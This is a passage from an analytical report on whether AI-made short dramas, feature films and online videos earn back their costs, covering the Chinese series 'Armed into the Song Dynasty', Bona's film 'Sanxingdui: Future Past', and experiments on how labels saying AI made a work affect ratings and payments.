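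At 24 yuan per 10,000 plays, earning 7.7 million yuan would take about 3.2 billion plays. The most-watched animated drama on Douyin in 2025 added only 1 billion that year, so a studio with average luck could not survive on premium dramas if its failures earned nothing. If it spent 10,000 yuan on each drama instead, a hit would need to earn only 770,000 yuan, which would take about 320 million plays. Studios therefore have a strong reason to make large numbers of very cheap dramas, even though most fail.

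The studio could also have no hits at all. If each drama has an independent 1.3% chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.987¹⁰⁰, or 27%. At Huang's rate of 0.5%, it is 61%. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the studio would need to make about 230 dramas at the higher rate or 600 at the lower one.

A studio that chooses good stories and tests them cheaply should do better than average. Lao Shiyi (老十一), the small team behind the best-known AI drama of 2026, tried mass production before switching to fewer titles.

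### *Armed into the Song Dynasty*

*Armed into the Song Dynasty* (持械入宋) is about five modern soldiers who land in northern China in the early twelfth century, a few years before the Song dynasty loses its capital to invaders. They have rifles and medical supplies, but their fuel and ammunition run out and their guns sometimes jam. They also have to deal with taxes, household registration and court politics. The first season came out on 21 August 2026, and by early November there were ten seasons and about 1,000 episodes.

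The planner, Zhang Hansheng, is 54 and lives in Shijiazhuang, near Beijing. He started reading a lot of online novels while looking after his father, took up AI video in March 2025 and paid 1,000 yuan for an online course, according to 凤凰网科技's *对话120亿播放《持械入宋》主创* (2026). The second drama he made on his own got 160 million plays on Douyin but was taken off Hongguo after six days for breaking content rules. His team grew to five crews producing around 20 dramas a month. Zhang says they strung together almost any usable shots because the members needed an income.

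The team then cut its output to fewer than ten dramas a month and spent longer on scripts. Zhang found the novel behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty* in a library of stories that short-drama makers can adapt. The novel had fewer than 100,000 clicks, and the rights were free. Two people spent a week making the first ten episodes, and those episodes convinced the team that the idea worked.

Six people made the series from their own homes. One was a mother who also ran a barbecue stall at night, another dispatched ride-hailing cars, and a third delivered wholesale goods by truck, Zhang says in an interview with Yicai (袁 (2026), in *《持械入宋》总策划：“草台班子”如何做出爆款短剧？*). Each took a run of chapters and did everything from the script to the final edit, using a shared library of reference images. An ordinary shot took about three attempts, and a complicated battle often took more than ten. The team pays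 some members by the minute of accepted footage, so those members bear part of the cost of rejected clips.

Xinhua gives the series more than 4 billion views, while the makers claim 12 billion, an average of 12 million per episode if each episode counts separately. 愛傳媒's *AI短劇殺出40億播放量《持械入宋》草根30人團隊打造北宋戰爭大戲* (2026) reports that the series had passed 4 billion by 8 October, so Xinhua's figure appears to be out of date. The article also repeats a popular story that the makers were former financial analysts, which Zhang denies.

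The team confirmed to 钛媒体 that the series cost about 1 million yuan, all of it for computing. That is about 1,000 yuan an episode, excluding the makers' time. The team spent nothing on promotion. Zhang says reports that the series had earned 10 million yuan are too high, though some payments were still due in November. Earnings of less than 10 million yuan from 12 billion views would be under 8.4 yuan per 10,000 views, about a third of the rate in the DoNews headline. Zhang says there is no fixed rate per view.

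The series probably made a good profit for six people working from home, but it also shows how little money even an exceptional audience can bring in. In the portfolio example, if the failures earned nothing, ten seasons of one of the year's biggest hits might barely cover the cost of 100 premium dramas.

### Why did people watch?

Free viewing and an existing short-drama audience explain much of the growth in AI drama viewing. China had 696 million short-drama users in June 2025, before the surge in AI titles. DataEye's estimate of the AI audience rose by 480 million between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while official counts of all short-drama users rose by just over 100 million between mid-2025 and September 2026. Most new viewers of AI dramas must therefore have already been watching short dramas, and they could try an AI one without installing anything or paying. But live-action dramas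 were just as easy to try, so free viewing can't explain why people chose AI ones.

*2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise of short dramas to smartphones, recommendation algorithms, quick data on what people watch, and viewing during short breaks. Small screens also hide visual faults, which makes AI dramas easier to accept. But the 98.7% of AI dramas that miss DataEye's benchmark have the same advantage, so it doesn't explain why the others reach it.

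A related explanation is that people expect little of short dramas. Producers told 虎嗅网 that viewers care more about the story than the pictures, as long as the pictures are tolerable. But if viewers had low standards in general, many more dramas would succeed. The response to *Armed into the Song Dynasty* suggests that viewers can be demanding about the writing. Fans checked its official ranks and battles against the historical record, and some complained about padding and artificial-looking faces.

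AI makes armies, monsters and ancient cities affordable. Eleven of the 20 most-watched animated dramas on Douyin in 2025 were fantasies about immortals and magic, while the live-action list was full of family quarrels and humiliated heroes taking revenge. Both *Guixu* and *Armed into the Song Dynasty* fit this pattern. But most AI dramas don't use this advantage. More than 60% of those released in the second quarter of 2026 had realistic subjects, and most of the lifelike ones copied popular live-action genres, according to the association. Spectacle therefore explains some of the hits much better than it explains why so many AI dramas are made.

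The effect of fast feedback is harder to isolate. The makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* read the comments every day and discussed viewers' corrections in a group chat, according to 紫牛新闻's *6个普通人是如何做出爆款AI短剧《持械入宋》的？* (2026). The first season did only moderately well, the fourth topped Hongguo's chart of new AI dramas, and the ninth and tenth won praise for their improved lighting. A live-action crew that has already filmed the whole series can't use comments this way. But the team also moved to a better video model during the run, and word of mouth takes time to build, so the comments may not be the main reason for the show's success.

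### How much did the state help?

Local governments offer up to 2 million yuan per drama, according to The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined*, but the article exaggerates when it says the Chinese government was "subsidising the whole thing". Linping, a district in eastern China, set aside more than 100 million yuan for creators, enough for only about 50 dramas at the maximum rate. Paying even 10,000 yuan for each of the year's roughly 500,000 AI dramas would cost 5 billion yuan.

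Much of the support goes to businesses and infrastructure. An industrial zone in Beijing gives small studios vouchers for computing, and Shenzhen's 2026 scheme covers service centres, technology, industry events and talent agencies (深圳市文化广电旅游体育局's *2026年深圳市推动数字创意产业高质量发展项目微短剧产业服务扶持计划申报指南* (2026)). A district of Shijiazhuang has given Zhang's team two years of rent-free office space, but the team still makes its dramas at home. Subsidies can increase the number of dramas and keep weak studios in business, but they don't make people watch.

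### Do live-action dramas still earn the most?

Live-action short dramas probably earn more than AI ones as a group. The whole short-drama market should exceed 120 billion yuan in 2026, according to a Beijing industry association, so DataEye's figure of 40 billion for AI dramas would leave about two-thirds for live-action. Live-action dramas are also a minority of new titles, so each earns much more on average. If AI makes 75% of new titles, the average live-action drama earns about six times as much as the average AI one. If AI makes 94%, it earns about 31 times as much. These ratios are based only on new titles, so they are too high to the extent that older live-action dramas are still earning. Live-action dramas also cost about ten times as much to make as premium AI ones, so higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit.

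The 20 most-watched live-action dramas on Douyin gained 24.4 billion plays in 2025, compared with 5.8 billion for the 20 most-watched animated ones. The top live-action title had 1.6 billion plays and the top animated one had 1 billion, but the gap was much wider further down the lists. The Next Web also says the highest-earning dramas still tend to have human actors, though it gives no earnings for individual titles.

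AI dramas have been catching up since then. They made up 38% of the top 100 short dramas in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. If the makers' count is right, *Armed into the Song Dynasty* averaged 1.2 billion views per season across all platforms in less than three months, about as many as a leading live-action drama gained on Douyin in all of 2025. A short drama can clearly now be a hit without human actors, though one exceptional series isn't enough to show that AI dramas have caught up with live-action ones.

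Government policy also favours live-action dramas, so future revenue will be a less reliable guide to what viewers prefer. Wang Xiaoliang, the official in charge of online video at the regulator, said in September that live-action dramas were the mainstay of quality work. He wants platforms to give them their own sections and more money, according to the state news site Xinhuanet (陈, 2026, *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*).

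### The rules of 2026

China's first national regulation specifically for short dramas took effect on 1 September 2026. It sets out how producers register dramas and how officials and platforms review them, and it requires a prominent notice on every AI-generated episode. Separate requirements include getting explicit consent before using a person's face or voice.

According to The Next Web, productions costing more than 1 million yuan need approval from a provincial authority, while platforms check those with the smallest budgets themselves. Most AI dramas cost far less than 1 million yuan. In the second quarter, 239,000 short dramas came out, but producers registered only 461 "key" short dramas with the authorities, so platforms do nearly all the checking.

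The authorities removed 68,000 short dramas in the first eight months of 2026 for vulgar or harmful content, unsuitable treatment of children, or piracy. AI dramas made up more than 90% of the material they acted against. That is close to the regulator's figure for AI's share of releases, so by that figure AI dramas were not much more likely than live-action ones to break the rules. The association's figure for AI's share is lower, and by that figure AI dramas were much more likely to break them.

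In November the regulator began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic dramas. The campaign could help careful producers by removing some of their competition, but review also delays popular series. 袁 reports that Zhang's team was still changing parts of the eleventh season to satisfy reviewers a week before its planned mid-November release.

*Armed into the Song Dynasty* became a sensation in the two months after the labelling rule took effect, and its viewers openly discussed how artificial it looked. Many people who played AI songs may not have known what they were hearing, but millions were willing to watch this series knowing that AI had made it, at least when it was free.

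## Can AI-made feature films and online video earn back their cost?

AI-made short dramas found their audience on phone apps that are mostly free, but cinema audiences have to buy a ticket first. Bona Film Group, the Chinese studio behind war epics such as *The Battle at Lake Changjin*, released *Sanxingdui: Future Past* in cinemas on 23 October 2026, and very few people bought tickets.

### From a free drama to a cinema film

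The film is named after an archaeological site in Sichuan famous for its bronze masks. Bona first made the site the subject of a 13-episode AI short drama, which it released on Douyin in July 2024. 罗文利 reports that the drama had more than 200 million plays by October 2026 and that its success gave the team the confidence to make a feature. But free plays are weak evidence that people will buy tickets, and they earn little. At the 24 yuan per 10,000 plays reported for another AI drama, 200 million plays would bring in about 480,000 yuan.

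Regulators approved the film in April 2026 as an animated feature because they had no separate process for AI films, according to Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026). The finished film carries a notice that AI generated all the pictures and some of the sound, as 石 (2026) reports in *首部拿“龙标”的AI电影票房破50万，100分钟留得住观众吗？*

The film attracted more interest from investors than from cinemagoers. After Bona announced the release date in late September, its shares rose by the maximum allowed in a day three times in six trading days. The company's market value rose from about 8.7 billion yuan to as much as 10.5 billion, an increase about a thousand times the film's later box office takings. Bona's AI productions had earned 1.93 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or 0.42% of its revenue, according to 北京商报's *首部AI院线长片定档 博纳影业两连板* (2026).

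### One viewer per screening

Cinemas showed the film about 11,000 times on its opening day, 2.9% of all screenings nationwide. It took in 317,000 yuan that day, according to 钛媒体's *首部AI电影进院线* (2026), or about 29 yuan per screening. Most tickets cost between 20 and 50 yuan, so the average screening had roughly one viewer. On the Sunday, the average was 1.1 viewers, according to 财联社's *首部AI院线电影遇冷，上映3天收获115万票房* (2026).

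The A.V. Club's *China's first fully AI movie fails to generate an audience* (2026) gives an average of $20 per screen. This is too high because the article divides four days of takings by the number of screenings on the first day. The opening-day average was a little over $4.

The film had grossed 1.21 million yuan ($181,000) by its fourth day and about 1.68 million by its eleventh. Its second weekend brought in at least 60% less than its first, according to *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (Lang, 2026). After three weeks, the total was about 1.8 million yuan. At 30 yuan each, that is about 60,000 tickets, or one for every 3,300 plays of the free drama.

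Chinese cinema takings over the first ten months of the year fell 30% from 2025, TechSpot reports, partly because the animated hit *Nezha 2* had made early 2025 unusually good. But *Sanxingdui* did badly even compared with other films showing at the time. On its second day it had about 3% of screenings and 1% of takings, so its screenings earned about a third as much as the average.

### What the film needed to take

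In China, 5% of a ticket's price usually goes to a national film fund and about 3.3% to tax. The producer and distributor then share up to 43% of what is left, and cinemas keep the rest:

(100% − 5% − 3.3%) × 43% ≈ 39.4% of the ticket price.

To recover 10 million yuan, Bona would therefore need

10 million ÷ 0.394 = 25.4 million yuan

in ticket sales, about 14 times what the film took in three weeks. That is around 850,000 tickets at 30 yuan.

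The real requirement was higher because Bona substantially reduced its own share to encourage cinemas, 钛媒体 reports, though it did not disclose the new figure. The budget is also uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*, puts it at "tens of millions" of yuan, while Chinese reports use a phrase meaning on the order of ten million. The larger figure may be a mistranslation, but the size of the team suggests that ten million is too low. The table gives the ticket sales needed under different assumptions, excluding promotion costs.

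| Cost to recover | If Bona receives 39.4% | If it receives 30% | If it receives 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million yuan | 25.4 million | 33.3 million | 50 million |
| 20 million yuan | 50.8 million | 66.7 million | 100 million |
| 30 million yuan | 76.1 million | 100 million | 150 million |

A live-action version costing 300 million yuan would have needed more than 760 million in ticket sales to break even. AI cut the audience the film needed by about 97%, but the film still fell far short. The saving is only a producer's estimate, and such estimates vary. 荔枝新闻's *AI电影三星堆未来往事票房遇冷，降本不等于创收* (2026) puts the cost of a live-action version at 800 to 900 million yuan.

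Bona could still sell the film to a streaming service. Even at the usual share of ticket sales, it would have earned only about 710,000 yuan from cinemas, so the streaming fee would have to be about 9.3 million yuan to cover the rest of the minimum budget.

### The complaints and Bona's reply

A Beijing cinemagoer surnamed Zhang told Chen that seeing an AI film was a novelty, but that the film had a heavy "AI flavor" and a "scattered and fragmented" plot. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) reports that a journalist from the news agency AFP found four people at one screening. One viewer there said the film fell short of human productions but that AI films might be worth the ticket price in future. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes mixed reactions online, from one person who was "totally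 traumatized" and another who liked the creative freedom that low costs allow.

Viewers repeatedly brought up price. 钛媒体 reported one comment that the film might become a legend if people could stream it free, but that nobody would pay for it yet. Another viewer thought it worth seeing for under 30 yuan. Jiang Defu, the chief producer, had asked cinemas to keep prices down, but they set their own, and most Beijing screenings cost 30 to 50 yuan. A discount of a few yuan would not have saved the film, and free tickets would have filled more seats without bringing in any revenue.

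Feng Anrong, a director who runs an AI studio, told Chen that the core problem was "the disconnect between content and the market", not the technology. But content and technology are hard to separate in this case, because Bona's writers had to change at least one scene, the failed hug, to suit the model. If the team made many changes like that, the software's limits may have helped make the story feel disjointed.

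Jiang says the film was an experiment. He told 钛媒体 that the most important thing was to get through the whole process, from development to censorship and release, and that Bona didn't really calculate the box office. He compares the film to China's first digitally shot cinema film, which he promoted more than twenty years ago, when many cinemas refused to install digital projectors. Digital cameras and projectors eventually took over, but they didn't replace the actors, whereas Bona was asking people to pay for a film without any.

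Bona can reuse the production system and the digital ancient city. But even if half the minimum budget was an investment in those, recovering the other 5 million yuan would have required 12.7 million in ticket sales, seven times what the film took. The investment is also worth something only if later films use it profitably.

Lang reports that Bona has another AI science-fiction film in production and a mythological one in development. The first, *计划外：广寒行动*, is about a Moon base that loses contact with its engineers. 中国电影报道's *AI电影计划外广寒行动开机* (2026) lists shooting among the film's production stages, so the film may not be wholly synthetic. The film's director, Li Tian'ang, told 罗文利 that current models can generate a formation of a hundred people. He said that showing a thousand on a cinema screen requires joining images or generating them in parts, because otherwise the soldiers at the edges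 have deformed faces.

### What can one flop show?

Most low-budget films lose money in cinemas whoever makes them, though reliable loss rates are hard to find. Suppose the rate is four in five. If AI films had exactly the same chances as others, a single AI film would still fail 80% of the time. It would take 14 failures in a row before the probability of such bad luck fell below 5%:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%.

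Bona also spent little on promoting *Sanxingdui*, and the film's synthetic cast could not give interviews or draw existing fans. At the premiere, the film critic Tan Fei joked that it was the first premiere he had attended without actors and that it was a bit awkward. A producer who replaces known performers saves their fees but has to find another way to attract attention.

The flop is strong evidence against the idea that people will buy tickets because a film is the first of its kind. *Sanxingdui* was the first of its kind, and it had thousands of screenings and a lot of press coverage. 李欣媛 (2026), in *《三星堆：未来往事》之后，AI院线电影何去何从？*, argues that the label can create curiosity but not lasting demand, and that even the curiosity will fade as AI spectacle fills people's phones. An AI director told 李欣媛 that the comments on AI works people like are about the plot and characters, not AI. That was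 largely true of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* as well.

*Niu Lai*, the crude animated film that became a hit two months earlier, complicates the claim that low cost is AI's great advantage. Xin Yumeng and his mother reportedly made it for $200. Lang's description of the modelling suggests that they built the computer animation themselves, and The A.V. Club treats the film as a human-made oddity. The $200 can't include their labour. If each had worked on it for a year at a salary of 100,000 yuan, the cost would be about $30,000, the same as *Guixu* and a fiftieth of *Sanxingdui*'s minimum budget.

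If its makers and distributor received the usual share of *Niu Lai*'s 64.29 million yuan in ticket sales, they would get about 25 million, enough to cover the cost of *Sanxingdui* twice. But *Niu Lai* opened far worse than *Sanxingdui*, and without the online clips that later drew audiences, almost nobody would have seen it, as happens with many human-made films. People enjoyed its faults partly because they liked the mother and son behind it. They might be less forgiving of similar faults in an AI film from a large studio, though one unusual hit is too little evidence to be sure.

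### Other AI features

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science-fiction anthology from the AI studio Fable and Zack London, who built an online following with AI shorts under the name Gossip Goblin. It opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. Its visuals are AI-generated, but the voices and music are human, according to The Rundown AI's *‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ tests whether audiences want AI films* (2026).

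London says about 31 people worked on it for a year, 60 hours a week. Over 50 weeks, that is

31 × 60 × 50 = 93,000 hours.

At an assumed $20 an hour, the labour would cost nearly $1.9 million. If the producer receives $3.20 a ticket, as in the earlier invented example, the film must sell about 580,000 tickets to cover its labour, and more to cover computing and promotion. A limited run in one city can't sell that many, so the film will probably depend on a wider release or a streaming sale. The Academy also ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature award, which removes one possible source of publicity.

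The Rundown AI also cites a July 2025 survey in which 73% of American adults preferred human-driven content in films, and a September 2026 survey in which 46% of British viewers aged 16 to 24 said extensive use of AI made them less likely to watch something. But 580,000 people is less than a quarter of one percent of American adults, so a film at this cost can succeed even if most people dislike the idea of it, provided its makers can reach the minority who don't.

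*Critterz*, an animated feature that OpenAI supported with tools and computing, was more ambitious. In 2025 its makers announced a budget of under $30 million and aimed for the Cannes festival in May 2026, but no box-office result appears to have been published. At the same $3.20 a ticket, a $30 million film would need more than 9 million ticket buyers to earn back its budget, many more than *Sanxingdui* needed. Using AI does not keep the risk low if a producer spends the savings on a bigger film.

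Much of the money for long AI works now comes from companies that don't depend on ticket sales. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies* describes the AI films that the television maker TCL produced for its advertising-funded streaming service. Hunan TV, a major Chinese broadcaster, put a 30-episode AI series in its prime-time schedule on 31 August 2026. The Chinese streaming service iQiyi plans to offer more AI films of over an hour, some for cinemas and some for its own subscribers, 石 reports. Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that streaming may suit AI films better than cinemas unless they can match *Avatar* or *Nezha 2*.

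Hollywood investors are also paying in advance. *The Gifted*, an AI-generated trailer, won a competition that puts $2.5 million towards making it into a feature, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, has announced an AI studio and says the output was "slop" until very recently. Elon Musk promised a feature-length AI version of the *Odyssey* by the end of 2026. The first seven-minute instalment came out free on his social network, X, and critics disliked its pictures and storytelling, Chen reports. These projects show that some wealthy people expect AI features to improve, but none has yet sold many tickets.

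### Online video outside China's drama apps

Online videos are free to watch, but their makers can earn a share of the advertising revenue. YouTube's standard terms give channels 55% of this revenue from ordinary videos and 45% of the amount YouTube allocates to creators of Shorts, its vertical clips. To qualify, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. Videos made with AI are eligible, but YouTube clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced and repetitive ones are not.

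Kapwing assumed earnings of $2.12 per thousand YouTube views for AI music. At that rate, a ten-minute video would break even at these levels:

| Production cost per minute | Cost of ten minutes | Views needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 86 yuan (cheapest animated drama) | $130 | 61,000 |
| 1,000 yuan (premium AI drama) | $1,500 | 710,000 |
| 2,000 yuan (*Guixu*, computing only) | $3,000 | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 yuan (*Sanxingdui*, minimum) | $150,000 | 71 million |

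Rates vary a lot with the subject and the viewers' country, and Shorts usually earn much less, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest that a cheap AI video can pay for itself with a modest audience. Cinema-quality work would need to be among the most popular videos online, since *Sanxingdui* would need about 700 million views to earn back its whole budget.

The AI short *Zombie Scavenger* passed 100 million views across several platforms, according to KrASIA's *Inspired by viral hits, aspiring filmmakers are using AI*. Its creator, Liu Ziyu, worked in real estate in Yunnan. Those views would have earned Liu $212,000 if all were paid at the YouTube rate, or $36,000 at 24 yuan per 10,000 views. The film also brought an offer from a Hollywood producer, which could be worth more than either amount. A free short can advertise the skills of someone without film training, even if it earns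 little.

Selling abroad takes more than subtitles. *Zombie Scavenger* is subtitled in English, but someone in the industry who has dealt with Liu told KrASIA that Liu speaks little English and doesn't know how to get past China's internet controls. The language barrier may matter less to foreign viewers. A TechSpot writer's elderly father watches AI-generated Chinese clips for hours every day without understanding Mandarin. That is only one anecdote, and companies that sell AI dramas abroad would still need advertisers or subscribers to pay for such viewing.

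OpenAI tried to build an audience for Sora, its app for making AI videos. In late 2025 Disney agreed to let users generate clips with its characters and to show a selection on Disney+. It would also become a major OpenAI customer, according to 404 Media's *Disney’s OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood*. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, and the Disney agreement collapsed, which 404 Media calls the "complete and utter failure" of both the app and the agreement.

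Disney's popular characters should have made Sora's videos easier to sell, but computing costs are a much bigger problem for video generators than for song generators. At ByteDance's current price of about $13.50 a minute, a person who makes three ten-second clips a day uses about $200 of computing a month. OpenAI's costs would have been lower than ByteDance's retail price, but even $50 a month is several times what Suno's average subscriber pays. An app for making videos for fun loses more money as people make more of them, unless it charges for each clip or sells a lot of advertising.

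### AI in films with human casts

A studio can save money with AI without asking audiences to accept a synthetic star. Ben Affleck said that *Animals*, a crime thriller he directed for Netflix, used AI "for lots of things". The film came out on 9 October 2026. Ganglani reports that Affleck was reluctant to say what the AI did because he thought films should "foster the illusion of reality". Netflix also used generative AI to create a building collapse in its series *El Eternauta* and finished the scene ten times faster than with ordinary visual effects, according to Gong (2026). Subscribers had already paid for Netflix and could still watch human actors.

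The hypothetical $20 million live-action film from earlier needs nearly 6.6 million ticket buyers. If visual effects account for $3 million of the budget and AI halves their cost, the film needs about 470,000 fewer ticket buyers, a reduction of 7%. The saving is much smaller than for the fully synthetic version, which needs 625,000 ticket buyers in total, but the film keeps its cast and the publicity they bring.

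The fully synthetic film can break even with a tenth of the audience that the live-action version needs, while the film with AI effects loses its advantage if news of the AI puts off more than 7% of ticket buyers. That gives studios a reason to keep quiet about using AI, as Affleck did. People mocked *Animals* online for its use of AI, and Marvel faced similar criticism in 2023 over the opening credits of its series *Secret Invasion*, Loynds reports. Online complaints don't measure how many people stopped watching. For a subscription service like Netflix, they matter financially only if people cancel or the company has to spend more to keep them.

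Bona's experiment may also be useful here. Jiang told reporters that AI could help live-action films with their most expensive crowd and landscape scenes, according to 石. Other productions could use the digital city from *Sanxingdui* as a background for actors.

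## Do people value a work less when they know a machine made it?

Cinemagoers disliked both the plot of *Sanxingdui* and its "AI flavor", so the film's failure can't show how much being made by AI hurt it. Researchers can isolate that effect in experiments by showing people the same work and changing only what they say about who made it.

Researchers ask three questions: whether people can tell that AI made a work, whether they rate it lower once they know, and whether they then pay less. They answer the first with a blind test, in which participants judge works without knowing who made them. For the other two, they tell a random group of participants that AI made the work, then compare that group's ratings or payments with those of people who were told something else or nothing. The label penalty is how much ratings or payments fall when people are told that AI made the work.

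Real payments are better evidence than survey answers, because people can say they would pay more for human music without having to do so. The two payment experiments below use a method that rewards honesty. Each person names the most they would pay, and a computer then picks a price at random. If the price is below that maximum, the person pays the price and gets the work. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to someone. If they say 60 and the price is 50, they overpay by 10 cents. If they say 20 and the price is 30, they miss a bargain, so their best choice is to say 40.

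### Can people tell?

In 2025, 97% of people failed a listening test by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. All three clips were rock, and the only human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). People did worse than random guessing, possibly because one misleading clip out of three can lower nearly everyone's score.

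Listeners also did worse than chance at telling AI music from human music in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025). About 80% thought a calm human-made track was AI-generated, and 77% thought its AI counterpart was human-made.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired human-made recordings with songs that Suno users had posted online, and analysed answers from 308 people who each heard four pairs. When listeners picked one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. For pairs that sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. Singing seems to help listeners identify the AI song when they have a similar human voice for comparison.

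These rates leave out the 43% of answers in which people said both songs were AI, neither was, or they couldn't tell. With those answers included, listeners picked out the AI song in only about 34% of pairs. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music. Someone using a streaming service hears one song at a time, with no matching human version, so the result for random pairs is probably the better guide to ordinary listening. The songs date from 2023 to early 2025, and generators have improved since.

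### Credit for people, blame for machines

When people aren't told who made a work, they tend to assume a human made it if they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and were asked to name a favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. People thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought the same of those pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

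Even the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those most favourable to it. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI picture as their favourite while believing a human had made it.

Believing that a person made a picture may make people like it more, or liking it may convince them that a person made it. The picture test can't separate these explanations, because people named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote each one. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human for each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that people treat their own enjoyment as evidence of a human author, though readers may have suspected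 AI before giving their ratings.

Music listeners behave similarly. Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track in *Understanding Listener Perceptions*, 32 believed it was human-made. An unlabelled AI song can therefore benefit from people's good opinion of human musicians. None of these studies measured payment, but they suggest that the earnings of unlabelled AI acts are a poor predictor of what the same songs would earn with a clear label.

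People who dislike a work sometimes also blame AI for it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of the reviews. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI and about 3% for all other books combined. Gardening books had the next highest share, 5.7%, partly because readers noticed AI-generated pictures and authors who did not seem to exist.

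Some reviewers had good evidence, such as text that looked copied from a chatbot. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, so the suspicion can hurt human authors too. The books were mostly non-fiction, and people buying a manual may mind AI for different reasons from people buying a novel. Suspicion doesn't necessarily ruin a book's reputation. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

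### Do people rate a work lower when they know?

In experiments with writing, people usually rate a work lower when they believe AI was involved, but the difference is small. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024 for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Participants read samples written with ChatGPT, and the researchers varied what they told them about the author. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Readers found the work less authentic, and the penalty also applied when they thought a person had written it with AI's help. The researchers tried giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

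Experiments with pictures in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also found that people valued the work less even when AI only assisted an artist. Producers who use AI for a few effects may therefore face some of the same reaction as those who generate everything.

The evidence for music is more mixed. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 people each rate 18 AI-generated instrumental excerpts from 1 to 5. One group knew that AI had made the music. A second was told that the excerpts came from film soundtracks, which implied human composers. The third was told that some pieces were by humans and some by AI, and had to guess which.

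The average rating was 3.15 for the "soundtracks", 2.87 for the music labelled AI and 2.89 for the unlabelled music. The AI label didn't measurably lower ratings. Music with the human label was rated higher, but the word "soundtrack" may have raised the ratings by itself, since people tend to like film music. The unlabelled group was also listening for AI, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated the music if they hadn't been thinking about AI.

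After adjustment for people's attitudes to AI and their personalities, the advantage of calling the music a soundtrack shrank to 0.21 points and could have been due to chance. Excerpts from Suno scored 0.59 points higher than those from a rival generator, Stable Audio, so the choice of generator affected ratings more than twice as much as the soundtrack label did.

A study from Stanford University and Reed College found that people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a human had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*. People can give a song the same score while paying less attention to it, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the ratings.

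### What people say about AI films

People accept some uses of AI in film much more readily than others, as *AI and Filmmaking poll results* shows:

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| All the pictures and sound, from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
| A whole film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% |
| AI characters in place of all the actors | 11% | 75% |

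The answers depend heavily on wording. Three times as many people accepted a film with entirely AI-generated pictures and sound when the question mentioned a human script as when it mentioned replacing actors, even though such a film has no human actors on screen either way. It is therefore risky to predict ticket sales from any one of these numbers. Acceptance may also differ from viewing, since people may watch films they find unacceptable and skip ones they accept but don't want to see.

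A Harvard laboratory asked people how they would feel if they learned that AI alone had made their favourite work of art. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change and nearly 5% said they would like it more, according to Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*. The question is a severe test because people had to imagine being wrong about who made a work they already love, whereas someone choosing an unfamiliar film has no such attachment.

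In Luminate's July 2026 survey of Americans, 13- to 17-year-olds were more often attracted than put off by AI in every kind of entertainment, while people over 55 were the most negative. The gap between 13- to 17-year-olds and 18- to 24-year-olds was 58 percentage points for films and series with AI-written scripts. AI films will find a friendlier audience in ten years if today's teenagers keep their views, but 18- to 24-year-olds grew up with much the same technology and don't share those views.

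### Paying for the end of a story

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested ratings and payments in the same experiment. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew AI had. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending. They also asked how many minutes of typing each person would do to read it.

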